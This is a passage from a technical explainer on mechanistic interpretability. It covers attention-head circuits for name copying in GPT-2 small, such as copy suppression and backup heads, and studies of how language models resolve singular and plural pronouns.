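Reversing the signal gives stronger evidence. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the name at that position"). To test this, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from altered sentences into the original. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but keeps John as the repeated name. Using random names removes the information about which name was repeated. Repeating Mary instead of John reverses both signals. The table gives the logit differences.

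| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary, and the name movers attend to the first "John". The six results nearly fit a sum,

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or reversed name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. It appears to be a relative position, since making the opening of the source sentences longer changed nothing (3.57 instead of 3.56) as long as the distance between the two "John" tokens stayed the same.

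When an S-inhibition head gives half its weight to "John", that attention is the main reason the model answers "Mary", though an analyst might mistake it for support for "John".

### Copy suppression

The negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but directly lower that name's logit. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of the output reversed, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid a large penalty when it is wrong.

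McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general job. On their account, the head attends to an earlier word because the model is about to repeat it. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 picks up this prediction in its query, attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the logit of "love", which gives the correct word, "war", a better chance.

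The head's weights support both halves of the account. McDougall and colleagues paired the query for each predicted token with the keys of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. They then calculated how the head changes the logits when it attends to each token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

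To measure how much of the head's effect this suppression explains, the researchers deleted everything except its negative effect on the tokens it attended to. They kept that effect only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. Let D₁ be the average change in the model's predictions after this deletion, and D₀ the change after replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share explained is 1 − D₁/D₀, which came to 76.9%. That is high for a single head over a broad sample of text, but almost a quarter remains unexplained, and the account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the suppression will occur.

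It is still uncertain why training produces such a head. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, which fits with hedging. McDougall and colleagues point out that the hedging could be a side effect of the head learning to correct indiscriminate copying.

In the sentence about the store, the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 then suppresses that prediction. The more strongly they predict "Mary", the more attention weight 10.7 puts on that token and the more it lowers the token's logit.

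### Sharp attention and a close result

This opposition means that two names can end up with similar logits even if no head splits its weight between them. Suppose a name mover and a negative head both give 0.9 of their weight to Mary and 0.05 to John. The name mover adds 4 logits per unit of weight, so it puts Mary ahead by 3.4. The negative head subtracts 3.5 per unit, which cuts that lead by nearly 3.0. Mary ends up about 0.4 ahead, which gives her a probability of about 0.6 if only the two names count. A plot of either head's attention would show nearly all the weight on Mary.

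Split attention and cancellation between heads have different remedies. If the name movers had divided their weight between the names, a sharper query would widen the gap between them. In this example the query is already sharp, and the gap widens only if the negative head is removed or attends less to Mary.

The real effect in GPT-2 small is more modest. In Wang and colleagues' isolated circuit, removing both negative heads raised the logit difference from about 3.1 to 4.07, so together the heads reduce the lead of "Mary" over "John" by about one logit. That takes "Mary" from 58 times as probable as "John" to 22 times, which is still far from a tie. Removing only one of the heads barely changed the difference, which was 3.13 without head 11.10 and 3.27 without 10.7. Copy suppression explains why. Without 10.7, the model still predicts "Mary" strongly when the next layer runs, so 11.10 has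 more to suppress.

### Backup heads

The name movers were replaceable too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The eight most influential of these that had no other label are called backup name movers.

Before the knockout, four of them already resembled weaker name movers. Two others, 10.2 and 11.9, attended equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copied both names. The model almost always gets the answer right despite this split, which does little damage because raising both names' scores equally leaves the difference between them unchanged.

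McDougall and colleagues found that the compensation has at least two sources. The negative heads account for 39% of it, because they have little left to suppress once the name movers stop predicting "Mary". In the knockout experiment, head 10.7 even began to contribute slightly in Mary's favor. Another source is the backup heads, which attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. The negative heads respond partly to the direction in the residual stream that stands for the predicted name, but removing that direction barely affected most backup heads, and it is still unclear what those heads respond to. Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards spare capacity.

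### Three names, or both names repeated

The rule of dropping the repeated name can also be tested on sentences outside the original templates. In "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", no name repeats, so the rule drops none and leaves Mary and John as equally good answers. We should therefore expect the query to contain nothing that favors either one. Wang and colleagues used such sentences only to supply replacement activations and did not report which name the model preferred, so they did not test this prediction.

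They did test passages in which both names occur twice. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day". The rule then drops both names, leaving none to predict. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked John above Mary in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. The drop came from repeating Mary's name rather than from adding a sentence, because when the added sentence mentioned John instead, the difference was 3.64 and the model ranked John first only 0.4% of the time.

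Why did the model still choose Mary in three quarters of the sentences? Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, using prompts that mention Mary two or three times and John twice. They compared the full model with the isolated circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Mentions of Mary | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
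|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With two mentions, the model's average lead of 2.12 logits corresponds to a probability of about 89% for Mary if only the two names count. (Nainani and colleagues describe this as choosing Mary about 89% of the time, but it follows from the average lead and is not a count of sentences, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 76.6%.)

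More strangely, the third column shows that the circuit that was supposed to implement the rule did better than the whole model on prompts where the rule fails. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The original circuit contains a path from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from the second "Mary", because the original sentences never repeated her name. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, which hides the repetition of "Mary". The test therefore gives the circuit a cue about which name to avoid that the full model doesn't have.

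Searching for the circuit again on the new prompts turned up the same 26 heads. Ten more connections brought in the second "Mary", and another ten brought in the third. The enlarged circuits reproduced a little over three quarters of the model's logit difference. GPT-2 small therefore applies its usual circuit to both repeated names at once.

The outcome depends on how the S-inhibition heads divide their weight. Head 8.6 split it about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but 7.3 and 7.9 still attended mostly to "John", and 8.10 leaned the same way. Path patching showed that the heads feeding the S-inhibition heads from the second "Mary" push the answer in the opposite direction from those at the second "John". Splitting attention therefore weakens the model's preference for "Mary" two steps before the answer, but the heads that did not split keep "Mary" ahead.

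It is less clear why those heads favor John's repetition. Nainani and colleagues found that the model performed better when Mary was the first name in the prompt. They traced part of this to head 2.2, which gave far more attention to whichever name came first. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the model also has to do well when John comes first. In all these prompts, John's second mention is also the latest name and the subject of the final clause. Either fact could mark him as the person to avoid, and these prompts don't let us tell which one does.

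### How much a head's label explains

The results with altered prompts suggest that the heads serve the same functions on new sentences, but that the rule is too simple to describe what they do together. Later studies also cast doubt on whether one label per head is enough.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split each head's weight matrices into separate directions by singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simpler ones. They trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's output. About 9% of the directions were enough to reproduce the model's predictions fairly closely on the two-name task, matching them exactly 77% of the time.

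They describe several functions in name mover 9.6. One direction separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for names and −4.4 for actions. Another responds strongly to people, and often more to a first mention than a later one. For example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second. A third picks out the first token of the text, with values 20 to 25 times as high as anywhere else.

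None of these directions obviously distinguishes the right name from the wrong one. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the names-and-actions direction gives 2.87 to "Jerry" and 2.78 to "Mary", though only "Jerry" is right. It could help the head find the candidates, but something else would have to select the right one. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their mask does not establish what each direction causes. Their work gives good reason to doubt that "name mover" fully describes head 9.6, but it doesn't overturn the evidence that the head copies names.

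The signals that reach a name mover can also change from prompt to prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding which earlier outputs a head's attention depends on. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the order of the names. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a feature onto "Kelly" that an automatic labeling method described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 wrote the same feature at "to", and the match led name mover 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". When the right answer was the first name in the pair, 9.9 relied on vaguer cues about sentence structure. So the name movers may respond to a property of the right name as well as avoiding the repeated one. Franco and colleagues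 treat the labels as suggestive because a language model wrote and judged them.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) sets a higher standard for all such claims by separating four kinds of evidence about a head. Removing the head may harm a behavior, its activation may contain readable information about the task, and restoring that activation may repair the harm. The fourth and hardest test is to move the activation into a different prompt and check whether the proposed computation moves with it.

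Quirke studied arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Restoring one head of Qwen2.5-7B at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage that removing it had done to sums with clock times. But when Quirke moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21. An activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head evidently carried something general about the prompt, not an instruction to add. No head that Quirke put through the fourth test clearly passed it. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the method had recovered known states only under limited conditions, so a failure does not prove that a head lacks a portable state.

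The same standard is useful for the two-name task, which Quirke did not test. The S-inhibition heads come closer to meeting it than most. Wang and colleagues reversed the model's answer by moving these heads' outputs between sentences, and they used sentences with random names in the same positions as a control. But all of these sentences came from the same small set of templates, and labels based on such a set can be too narrow. "Negative name mover" accurately described head 10.7 on this task, and on wider text this behavior proved to be one case of copy suppression.

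### Beyond GPT-2 small

Evidence about larger models is much more limited and mostly covers parts of the circuit. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but some of them did not attend to the two names, so the name movers there may work differently. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in the same model. The two heads that stood out most in their test of what a head attends to were among the three with the strongest effect against the correct name. They also found weaker cases in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, so copy suppression does not depend on dropout.

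Franco and colleagues compared GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M and the much larger Gemma-2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. The circuits they traced had an average of 85 components in GPT-2 small, 76 in Pythia and 87 in Gemma, so by this measure Gemma's circuits were not much larger. Pythia's circuits differed in that they grouped by the prompt's surface phrasing (such as "While" or "Then" at the start) instead of by name order. Only 31% of the signals in Gemma passed the researchers' test for having a meaningful description, compared with 63% in GPT-2 small.

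They also gave a multilingual model, mGPT, the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The same components performed the task in each language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Related languages had more similar circuits, although four languages provide only six pairs to compare. A head can therefore stay in the circuit while the signals it uses to select a name change with the language, as they did with the order of the names in GPT-2 small.

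## A pronoun with several possible antecedents

In "Ann told Eve that she had won", the word "she" could refer to either woman. Linguists use the term anaphora when one expression depends on another for its reference. The expression it depends on, here "Ann" or "Eve", is its antecedent. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same person or thing. The rule that GPT-2 small applies to Mary and John doesn't help here, because neither name occurs twice. A model has to rely on gender, grammar or meaning instead.

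Researchers test two versions of the problem. In coreference resolution, the text contains the pronoun and the model has to find the antecedent. In pronoun fidelity, it is clear who the sentence is about, and the model has to supply the pronoun the text used for that person earlier. A head could split its weight among several people in the first task and among several pronouns in the second.

### The most-attended word

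Early evidence came from translation. English "it" can become masculine, feminine, neuter or plural in Russian, depending on its antecedent, which is often in the previous sentence. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) built a model that could read the previous sentence only through a single attention layer. When "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, access to that sentence raised translation quality by 4.8 BLEU for feminine Russian pronouns and by 0.3 for masculine ones, which the model usually produced anyway.

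They then asked people to mark the antecedent of "it" in 500 examples. In the 79% where the annotators found one, the word with the most attention was part of the antecedent 72% of the time. Choosing the last noun was right in 54% of these cases, and a dedicated coreference program was right in 77%.

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) ran a similar test on the 144 heads of BERT, a model that reads the words on both sides of each position. A head's choice was the word to which it gave the most weight. One head in layer 5 chose a correct antecedent for 64% of pronouns. Choosing the nearest mention of anything was correct for 29%, and a simple rule-based system was correct for 70%.

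Neither score shows how much weight the top candidate received. With six candidates, a head might give the antecedent 0.90 and each of the others 0.02, or the antecedent 0.20 and each of the others 0.16. Both count as correct, but in the second case four fifths of what the head copies comes from the wrong words.

Voita and colleagues report that, on average, only 0.376 of the attention weight from "it" went to the words of the previous sentence combined. The rest went to punctuation and to the markers at the sentence's start and end, where the model seems to put weight when the context isn't useful. The average includes uses of "it" that have no antecedent in the previous sentence, so the weight may be higher where there is one. It is also an average over eight heads, so one head could still put nearly all its weight on the right noun.

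### Setting the weight by hand

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, tested whether the weight on the antecedent makes any difference. Their models had to rank German or French translations that differed only in a pronoun. They took one head at a time and forced its weight on the antecedent to either 0.01 or 0.99. To give a single token a share C of the weight, its score before the softmax has to be

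s = log( C / (1 − C) · Σ exp(sₖ) ),

where the sum runs over all the other tokens, whose scores stay as they were. The same method works for other pairs of words, such as a translated pronoun and the original one.

In the multilingual model NLLB-200, several heads that process the English text attended from the pronoun to its antecedent, but changing how much weight they gave it had no effect on how accurately the model chose the French pronoun. Mąka and colleagues suggest that such heads serve other tasks. Other heads may also have compensated for the change, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

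One head had a large effect in the smaller English-to-German model, which was right about 80% of the time before the intervention. Setting the head's weight on the antecedent to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, and setting it to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5 points. This is good causal evidence that too little weight on the antecedent can make a model answer incorrectly. But the researchers had to specify which word was the antecedent, so the gain includes both cases where the antecedent already had more weight than the other candidates, but still too little, and cases where a wrong word had more.

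Some heads that hardly attended to the antecedent also raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points when the researchers forced them to attend to it. The researchers then trained selected heads to attend more strongly to the antecedent without being forced. This raised accuracy by up to 5 points, with no loss of translation quality.

### The technician and the customer

Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, introduced the pronoun fidelity task with RUFF, a dataset of over five million very short stories. A typical story introduces one person with a pronoun, mentions a second person with a different pronoun, and returns to the first. For example, the first sentence of one story calls a technician "they", and the second calls a customer "she". The last sentence leaves a blank for the technician's pronoun: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair."

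The answer is "they". Two people who tried 600 such stories were each right 99.8% of the time. The researchers also tested 37 model variants with 11 million to 70 billion parameters, including BERT, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2. Adding one sentence about a second person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. With five such sentences, Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the test's four pronouns.

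Most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. In models that process text only from left to right, as Llama-2 does, the share of such errors grew with each added sentence and levelled off just below 85%. Many of the remaining errors matched the pronoun that the model favored for the occupation without a story. With five extra sentences, however, the wrong pronoun is both more recent and five times as frequent as the right one, so an induction head that splits its weight by frequency would favor it even without any preference for recent words. Only the stories with one extra sentence separate the effect of recency from that of frequency, because the two pronouns are equally frequent in them.

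Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the causes of these errors inside ten newer models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 families. They propose three mechanisms, which give three different answers in the story above:

- Group binding retrieves the technician and the pronoun from the introduction as one unit, and gives "they".
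- Recency repeats the latest pronoun in the story, and gives "she".
- Stereotype uses the pronoun that the model associates with technicians from training, and gives "he".

The researchers gave the models each story as a multiple-choice question and compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" as the first word of the response. The options came after the story in random order, so the last pronoun in the prompt was one of the options.

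Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 items each to separate the mechanisms. Every item pairs a base story with a source story, and they copy part of an activation from the source. In the source, two mechanisms lead to the same answer and the third leads to a different one. The table shows their example for each dataset. The letters in a dataset's name stand for the two mechanisms that lead to the same answer.

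| Dataset | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype | Mechanism isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR | she | she | he | Stereotype |
| GS | he | she | he | Recency |
| RS | she | he | he | Group binding |

### Distributed Alignment Search

An ordinary interchange intervention copies a whole activation, so it would move all three signals at once. Moving only one is difficult because a signal can be spread over many coordinates of the residual stream. Suppose a model stores the pronoun as the difference between two numbers (the second minus the first), and something unrelated as their sum. The base activation is (3, 1), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. The source activation is (1, 5), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 4. Keeping the base's sum and taking the source's difference gives (0, 4), which changes both coordinates even though only one signal has moved.

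Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such directions by training:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a hypothesis, such as recency, and runs the model on the base and source stories.
2. A rotation matrix R rewrites both activations in new coordinates, like the sum and the difference in the example.
3. Some of the source's new coordinates replace the base's. The inverse of R turns the result back into an ordinary activation, and the model finishes its run.
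4. Training adjusts R so that the model's answer more often matches the one that the hypothesis predicts for the source story.

If m is 1 for the coordinates to be swapped and 0 for the rest, the new activation is

h = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ R·h_base + m ∘ R·h_source],

where ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In plain DAS, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. The version that Trinley and colleagues used, Boundless DAS, learns this number too. It sets

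mᵢ = σ((i − c₁)/β) · σ((c₂ − i)/β),

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are boundaries that training can move. At first β is 50, and the mask fades in and out gradually, so many coordinates are partly swapped. By the end β is 0.1, and the coordinates between the boundaries swap completely while the others stay put.

The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of held-out story pairs for which the altered model gives the predicted answer. A high score shows that the directions can control the answer, but not how much the model relies on them in an ordinary run, because training selected directions specifically for producing the predicted answers.

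### Results by model

Trinley and colleagues ran the full search on six of the ten models. The table gives each mechanism's score on the dataset that isolates it.

| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
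| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Recency scores highest in four models and stereotype in two. But the three scores are often close, and a model could use the same directions for more than one mechanism. To check this, the researchers froze the rotation they learned for each mechanism and tried it on all three datasets.

Recency was clearly distinct from group binding and stereotype. In Qwen2.5-7B, its rotation scored 0.90 on the dataset that isolates recency, while the other two scored 0.32 and 0.39. Group binding and stereotype were much harder to tell apart from each other. In OLMo-2-13B, their scores were within 0.05 of each other on every dataset. On the dataset meant to isolate group binding, the group-binding rotation did not score highest in any of the six models. The two were somewhat easier to separate in Gemma-2-9B, where stereotype scored higher by about 0.2 or more on two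 datasets and lower on the third.

Trinley and colleagues say the overlap arises because both mechanisms link a pronoun to the occupation. The design of the test may also contribute. In their examples, the base and source stories are both about a technician, so the stereotype is "he" in both, and moving a pure stereotype signal should change nothing. If most pairs are like this, a high stereotype score must depend on something else in the activation.

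The label "stereotype" is also doubtful for some models. Without a story, OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for nearly every occupation and OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for most of them, so their choices reflect a default pronoun more than a stereotype about technicians or nurses.

### Adding the three mechanisms together

Since no single mechanism accounts for the models' answers, Trinley and colleagues combined them, borrowing a method from work on longer lists of entities. Let g, r and s be the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict. The score of a pronoun a is then

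logit(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. For instance, let the weights be 1 for group binding, 2 for recency and 1.5 for stereotype. In the technician's story, "they", "she" and "he" get probabilities of 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, so the model slightly favors the customer's pronoun. If the customer is "he" instead, recency and stereotype support the same pronoun, and "he" rises to 0.90. An uncertain answer can thus come from three mechanisms that each point firmly to a different pronoun.

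They fitted these weights for all ten models and report that the mixture accounts for 91 to 99.5% of behavior. This figure is the similarity between the mixture's probabilities and the model's, calculated as 1 minus their Jensen–Shannon divergence, not the share of answers the mixture gets right. Poor forecasts can still score high on this measure. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a forecast of one third for each scores about 0.83 (with logarithms to base 2). The model's probabilities came from runs in which the researchers had patched in a whole activation from the source story, so the mixture describes those altered runs, not the models' ordinary answers.

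Leaving out group binding changed the similarity by at most 0.024 in any model. Leaving out both recency and stereotype usually lowered it much more, for example to 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype, and that group binding contributes little.

The comparison is slightly unfair to group binding, which has one weight for all pronouns, while recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for "he", "she" and "they". Only separate weights can capture a general bias toward one pronoun, and some of these models have a strong one. With one distractor, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time when the answer was "they", 33% when it was "he" and 24% when it was "she". Recency doesn't explain the 97%, because a model that repeated the latest pronoun would never be right in these stories. Stereotype doesn't explain it either, because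 without a story Llama-3.1-8B chose "he" for most occupations. But the separate weights for recency and stereotype can still fit the frequent answers of "they".

In OLMo-2-13B, leaving out group binding even improved the fit, from 0.953 to 0.975, which the researchers interpret as a sign that group binding can add noise. But the full mixture is identical to the one without group binding when w_G is zero, so if fitted perfectly, it can't do worse on the same data. The improvement may only reflect imperfect training of the weights or a test on different data.

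### Two groups of copying heads

To find out which heads carry these signals, Trinley and colleagues used Feucht and colleagues' distinction between concept-level heads, which copy whole words by meaning, and token-level heads, which repeat exact tokens. They expected the concept-level heads to retrieve the technician's pronoun, whether from the story or from a stereotype, and the token-level heads to repeat the latest pronoun.

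The stories for this test call the technician "he" and the customer "she", and differ only in which of them is introduced first. For the concept route, the clean story introduces the technician first and the corrupted story introduces the customer first. The researchers patched each head's output at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much the log-probability of "he" rose. The latest pronoun in the clean story is "she", so a head that repeats the latest pronoun would promote "she", while a rise for "he" suggests that the head tracks the technician.

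They then disabled the highest-scoring heads one after another on 50 new examples for each route. The table gives the number of heads disabled and the accuracy before and after.

| Model | Concept heads | Accuracy | Token heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
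| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

The concept route is fairly localized in most of these models. Disabling eleven of its heads ruined the answers of the two smallest OLMo models, while disabling eleven random heads lowered their scores by at most 0.07. Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, since its score fell by 0.04, the same as when random heads were disabled. The example doesn't show whether these heads retrieve the pronoun from the story or from training, because "he" is also the stereotypical pronoun for a technician.

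Trinley and colleagues describe the token route as spread over many heads, each with a small effect. OLMo-2-1B fits this description, although disabling 72 random heads also lowered its accuracy by 0.22. Qwen2.5-7B does not fit, because disabling a single head nearly doubled its accuracy. Disabling token heads also helped Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers take both gains as evidence that the routes compete, and that without the token heads the model stops repeating the latest pronoun and gives the right one.

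The published description of the token test doesn't support that reading. The clean story ends with the technician's "he" and the corrupted story with the customer's "she", and the test is meant to find heads that raise "she". A head that repeats the latest pronoun would carry "he" over from the clean story, so it would rank near the bottom. The right pronoun is also the latest one in the clean story, so a gain in accuracy on that story can't show a switch from recency to group binding. If the paper's labels for the two stories are swapped, both problems disappear. But then the two tests would start from the same kind of story, and it would be odd for Llama-3.1-8B to start at 1.00 in one and 0.48 in the other.

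Trinley and colleagues report no attention weights, so none of this shows whether a single head splits its weight between the two pronouns. Their search would probably miss such a head, because a head that attended equally to "he" and "she" would produce much the same output in either order, and patching it would change little. The gain in Qwen2.5-7B suggests that different heads can support different answers. This is closer to the opposing effects of name movers and negative heads in GPT-2 small than to a split within one head.

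### Newer models and written reasoning

One distractor also lowered the accuracy of all ten models that Trinley and colleagues tested, by about 20 percentage points on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 34 points from 2024, because they used three options instead of four and a different prompt. Size alone doesn't prevent the error, since Llama-3.1-70B fell from 90% to 49%. Qwen2.5-72B fell only from 93% to 82%, the best result with a distractor.

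A model might do better if it first wrote down who uses which pronoun. In 2024, asking Flan-T5-XXL to think step by step made it less accurate, and it often gave an answer without working through the problem. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six Qwen and Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, code and logic. Over six datasets, including RUFF with and without a distractor, the trained versions were 31% more accurate in relative terms. They still did worse with a distractor than without one, and most were only slightly better than choosing at random between the two people's pronouns.

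Part of the gain came from following instructions better, since five of the six original models had no instruction training. The sixth, Llama-3.3-70B, got worse on RUFF stories without a distractor. Gautam read 116 answers that became correct after the training and found plausible reasoning about the people and pronouns in 78% of them. Some of this reasoning relied on gender stereotypes, so a model can argue for the right pronoun without basing its argument on what the story said about the technician.

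Both 2026 studies used models released in 2024 or 2025, so their accuracy figures may be well below what current frontier systems achieve.

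## A plural pronoun that needs two antecedents at once

Some pronouns refer to more than one person. In "John and Mary came to the shop. They bought some milk", the word "they" refers to both people, so a head that attends from pronouns to their antecedents should divide its weight between the two names.

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) studied how a model chooses the pronoun after "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". The natural choice is "them", although "her" is also possible. In a second version, "bike" replaces "sister", and since people don't usually wave at bikes, the pronoun should be "her". The researchers generated 300 sentence beginnings of each kind, all with the same number of tokens. For the interventions, they kept only the "sister" sentences where the model predicted the plural. They found the main circuit in Qwen3-1.7B, which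 has 28 layers with 16 heads each.

### What makes "them" likely

Before looking inside the model, Dang and colleagues used about 350 sentences to estimate what affects its choice. Their measure was the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. Adding up their regression coefficients gives these estimates for pairs of different gender:

| Second entity | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
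|---|---|---|
| Another name ("David") | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| A relative ("her brother") | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| An object ("her bike") | −0.53 | −0.63 |

When both entities are people, replacing "and" with "with" changes the model's more likely pronoun from plural to singular. The replacement matters much less for the bike, because the singular is already more likely there. Psychologists have found that human readers also use a plural pronoun more readily for similar entities and for entities joined by "and". However, the low figures for objects overstate the effect of similarity, because the verb alone rules out the bike as an antecedent.

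### Three groups of heads

Head 6 in layer 13 (L13H6) links pronouns to people already mentioned. It attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". When the researchers added "them" to the end of the sentence, the head attended from "them" to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "and" and "sister". They call it a pronoun interpretation head. It affects around 25% of the probability difference, but they suspect that it records who is who and does not directly help predict the next pronoun.

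L17H9, a plurality formation head, responds to whether the phrase makes a good group. From the final "at", it spreads its weight over all of "Mary and her sister", with slightly more on "and" and "sister". In the "bike" sentence, its weight extends only as far as "her". In "Mary with her sister", it attends to "Mary" and "with" but hardly at all to "sister". The head attends to the full phrase only in the version where the model favors the plural.

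Path patching showed that layer 23 is the only layer whose attention directly affects the plural's probability, and that the pronoun selection heads, L23H12 and L23H13, have the strongest effect. From "at", both heads attend to "Mary" and "sister" in the plural sentence, while in the "bike" sentence their weight goes to "Mary". They resemble the name movers of GPT-2 small, except that here the correct pronoun has two antecedents and the heads attend to both.

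"Sister" gets more weight than "Mary". Dang and colleagues subtracted the weight on the first entity from the weight on the second and found that the difference correlated with the plural's lead over the singular, at 0.78 for L23H12 and 0.77 for L23H13. These figures pool the "sister" and "bike" sentences, which differ in both attention and pronoun, so the contrast between the two sets could produce a high correlation by itself. Correlations within each set would show whether the difference in weight also predicts the pronoun among sentences of the same type.

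The direction of the imbalance seems odd because a head that put all its weight on "sister" would have the largest difference, yet we might expect it to favor "her", since a sister is one person. The position of "sister" presumably holds information about more than the sister.

### Where the choice is made

Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so its residual stream at "Mary" is the same whether a sister or a bike comes later. The model can represent Mary and her sister as a pair only from the second entity onward.

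Dang and colleagues tested this part of the circuit by separately patching the selection heads' queries, keys and values with activations from the "bike" sentence. Patching the query at "at" had no effect on the prediction, but patching the keys and values at the second entity strongly lowered the plural's probability. The selection heads therefore use much the same query in both sentences, and the difference lies in the keys and values at the second entity. By the time the model reaches "at", the position of "sister" already carries the information that decides between "them" and "her".

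This is the opposite of the two-name task, where the choice depended on the name movers' queries. A sharper query would not help with the plural pronoun. Patching the values is especially informative because it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

There are two complications. Qwen3-1.7B has only eight sets of keys and values for the 16 heads in each layer, so heads share them in pairs. If L23H12 and L23H13 are such a pair, which seems likely from their numbers, patching their keys and values changes both heads, and the comparison is fair only if the researchers also patched both queries together. The second complication is that the "bike" sentence removes a person as well as a group. The plural may have become less likely just because there was no longer a second person to wave at. Values from "Mary with her sister" would be a better test, since both people stay in the sentence.

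It is also less clear how the information gets to "sister". Dang and colleagues traced the selection heads' value at that position to heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21, and L17H9 had the strongest effect. They propose that L17H9 gathers the members of the group and passes them on. But a head writes only at the position it attends from, so what L17H9 gathers at "at" can't reach the value at "sister". It can reach the selection heads' query at "at", but that query made no difference. If L17H9 contributes to the value at "sister", it must do so from "sister" itself. Its attention pattern from "at" is then a sign that the model has recognized a group, but doesn't show how the model formed it.

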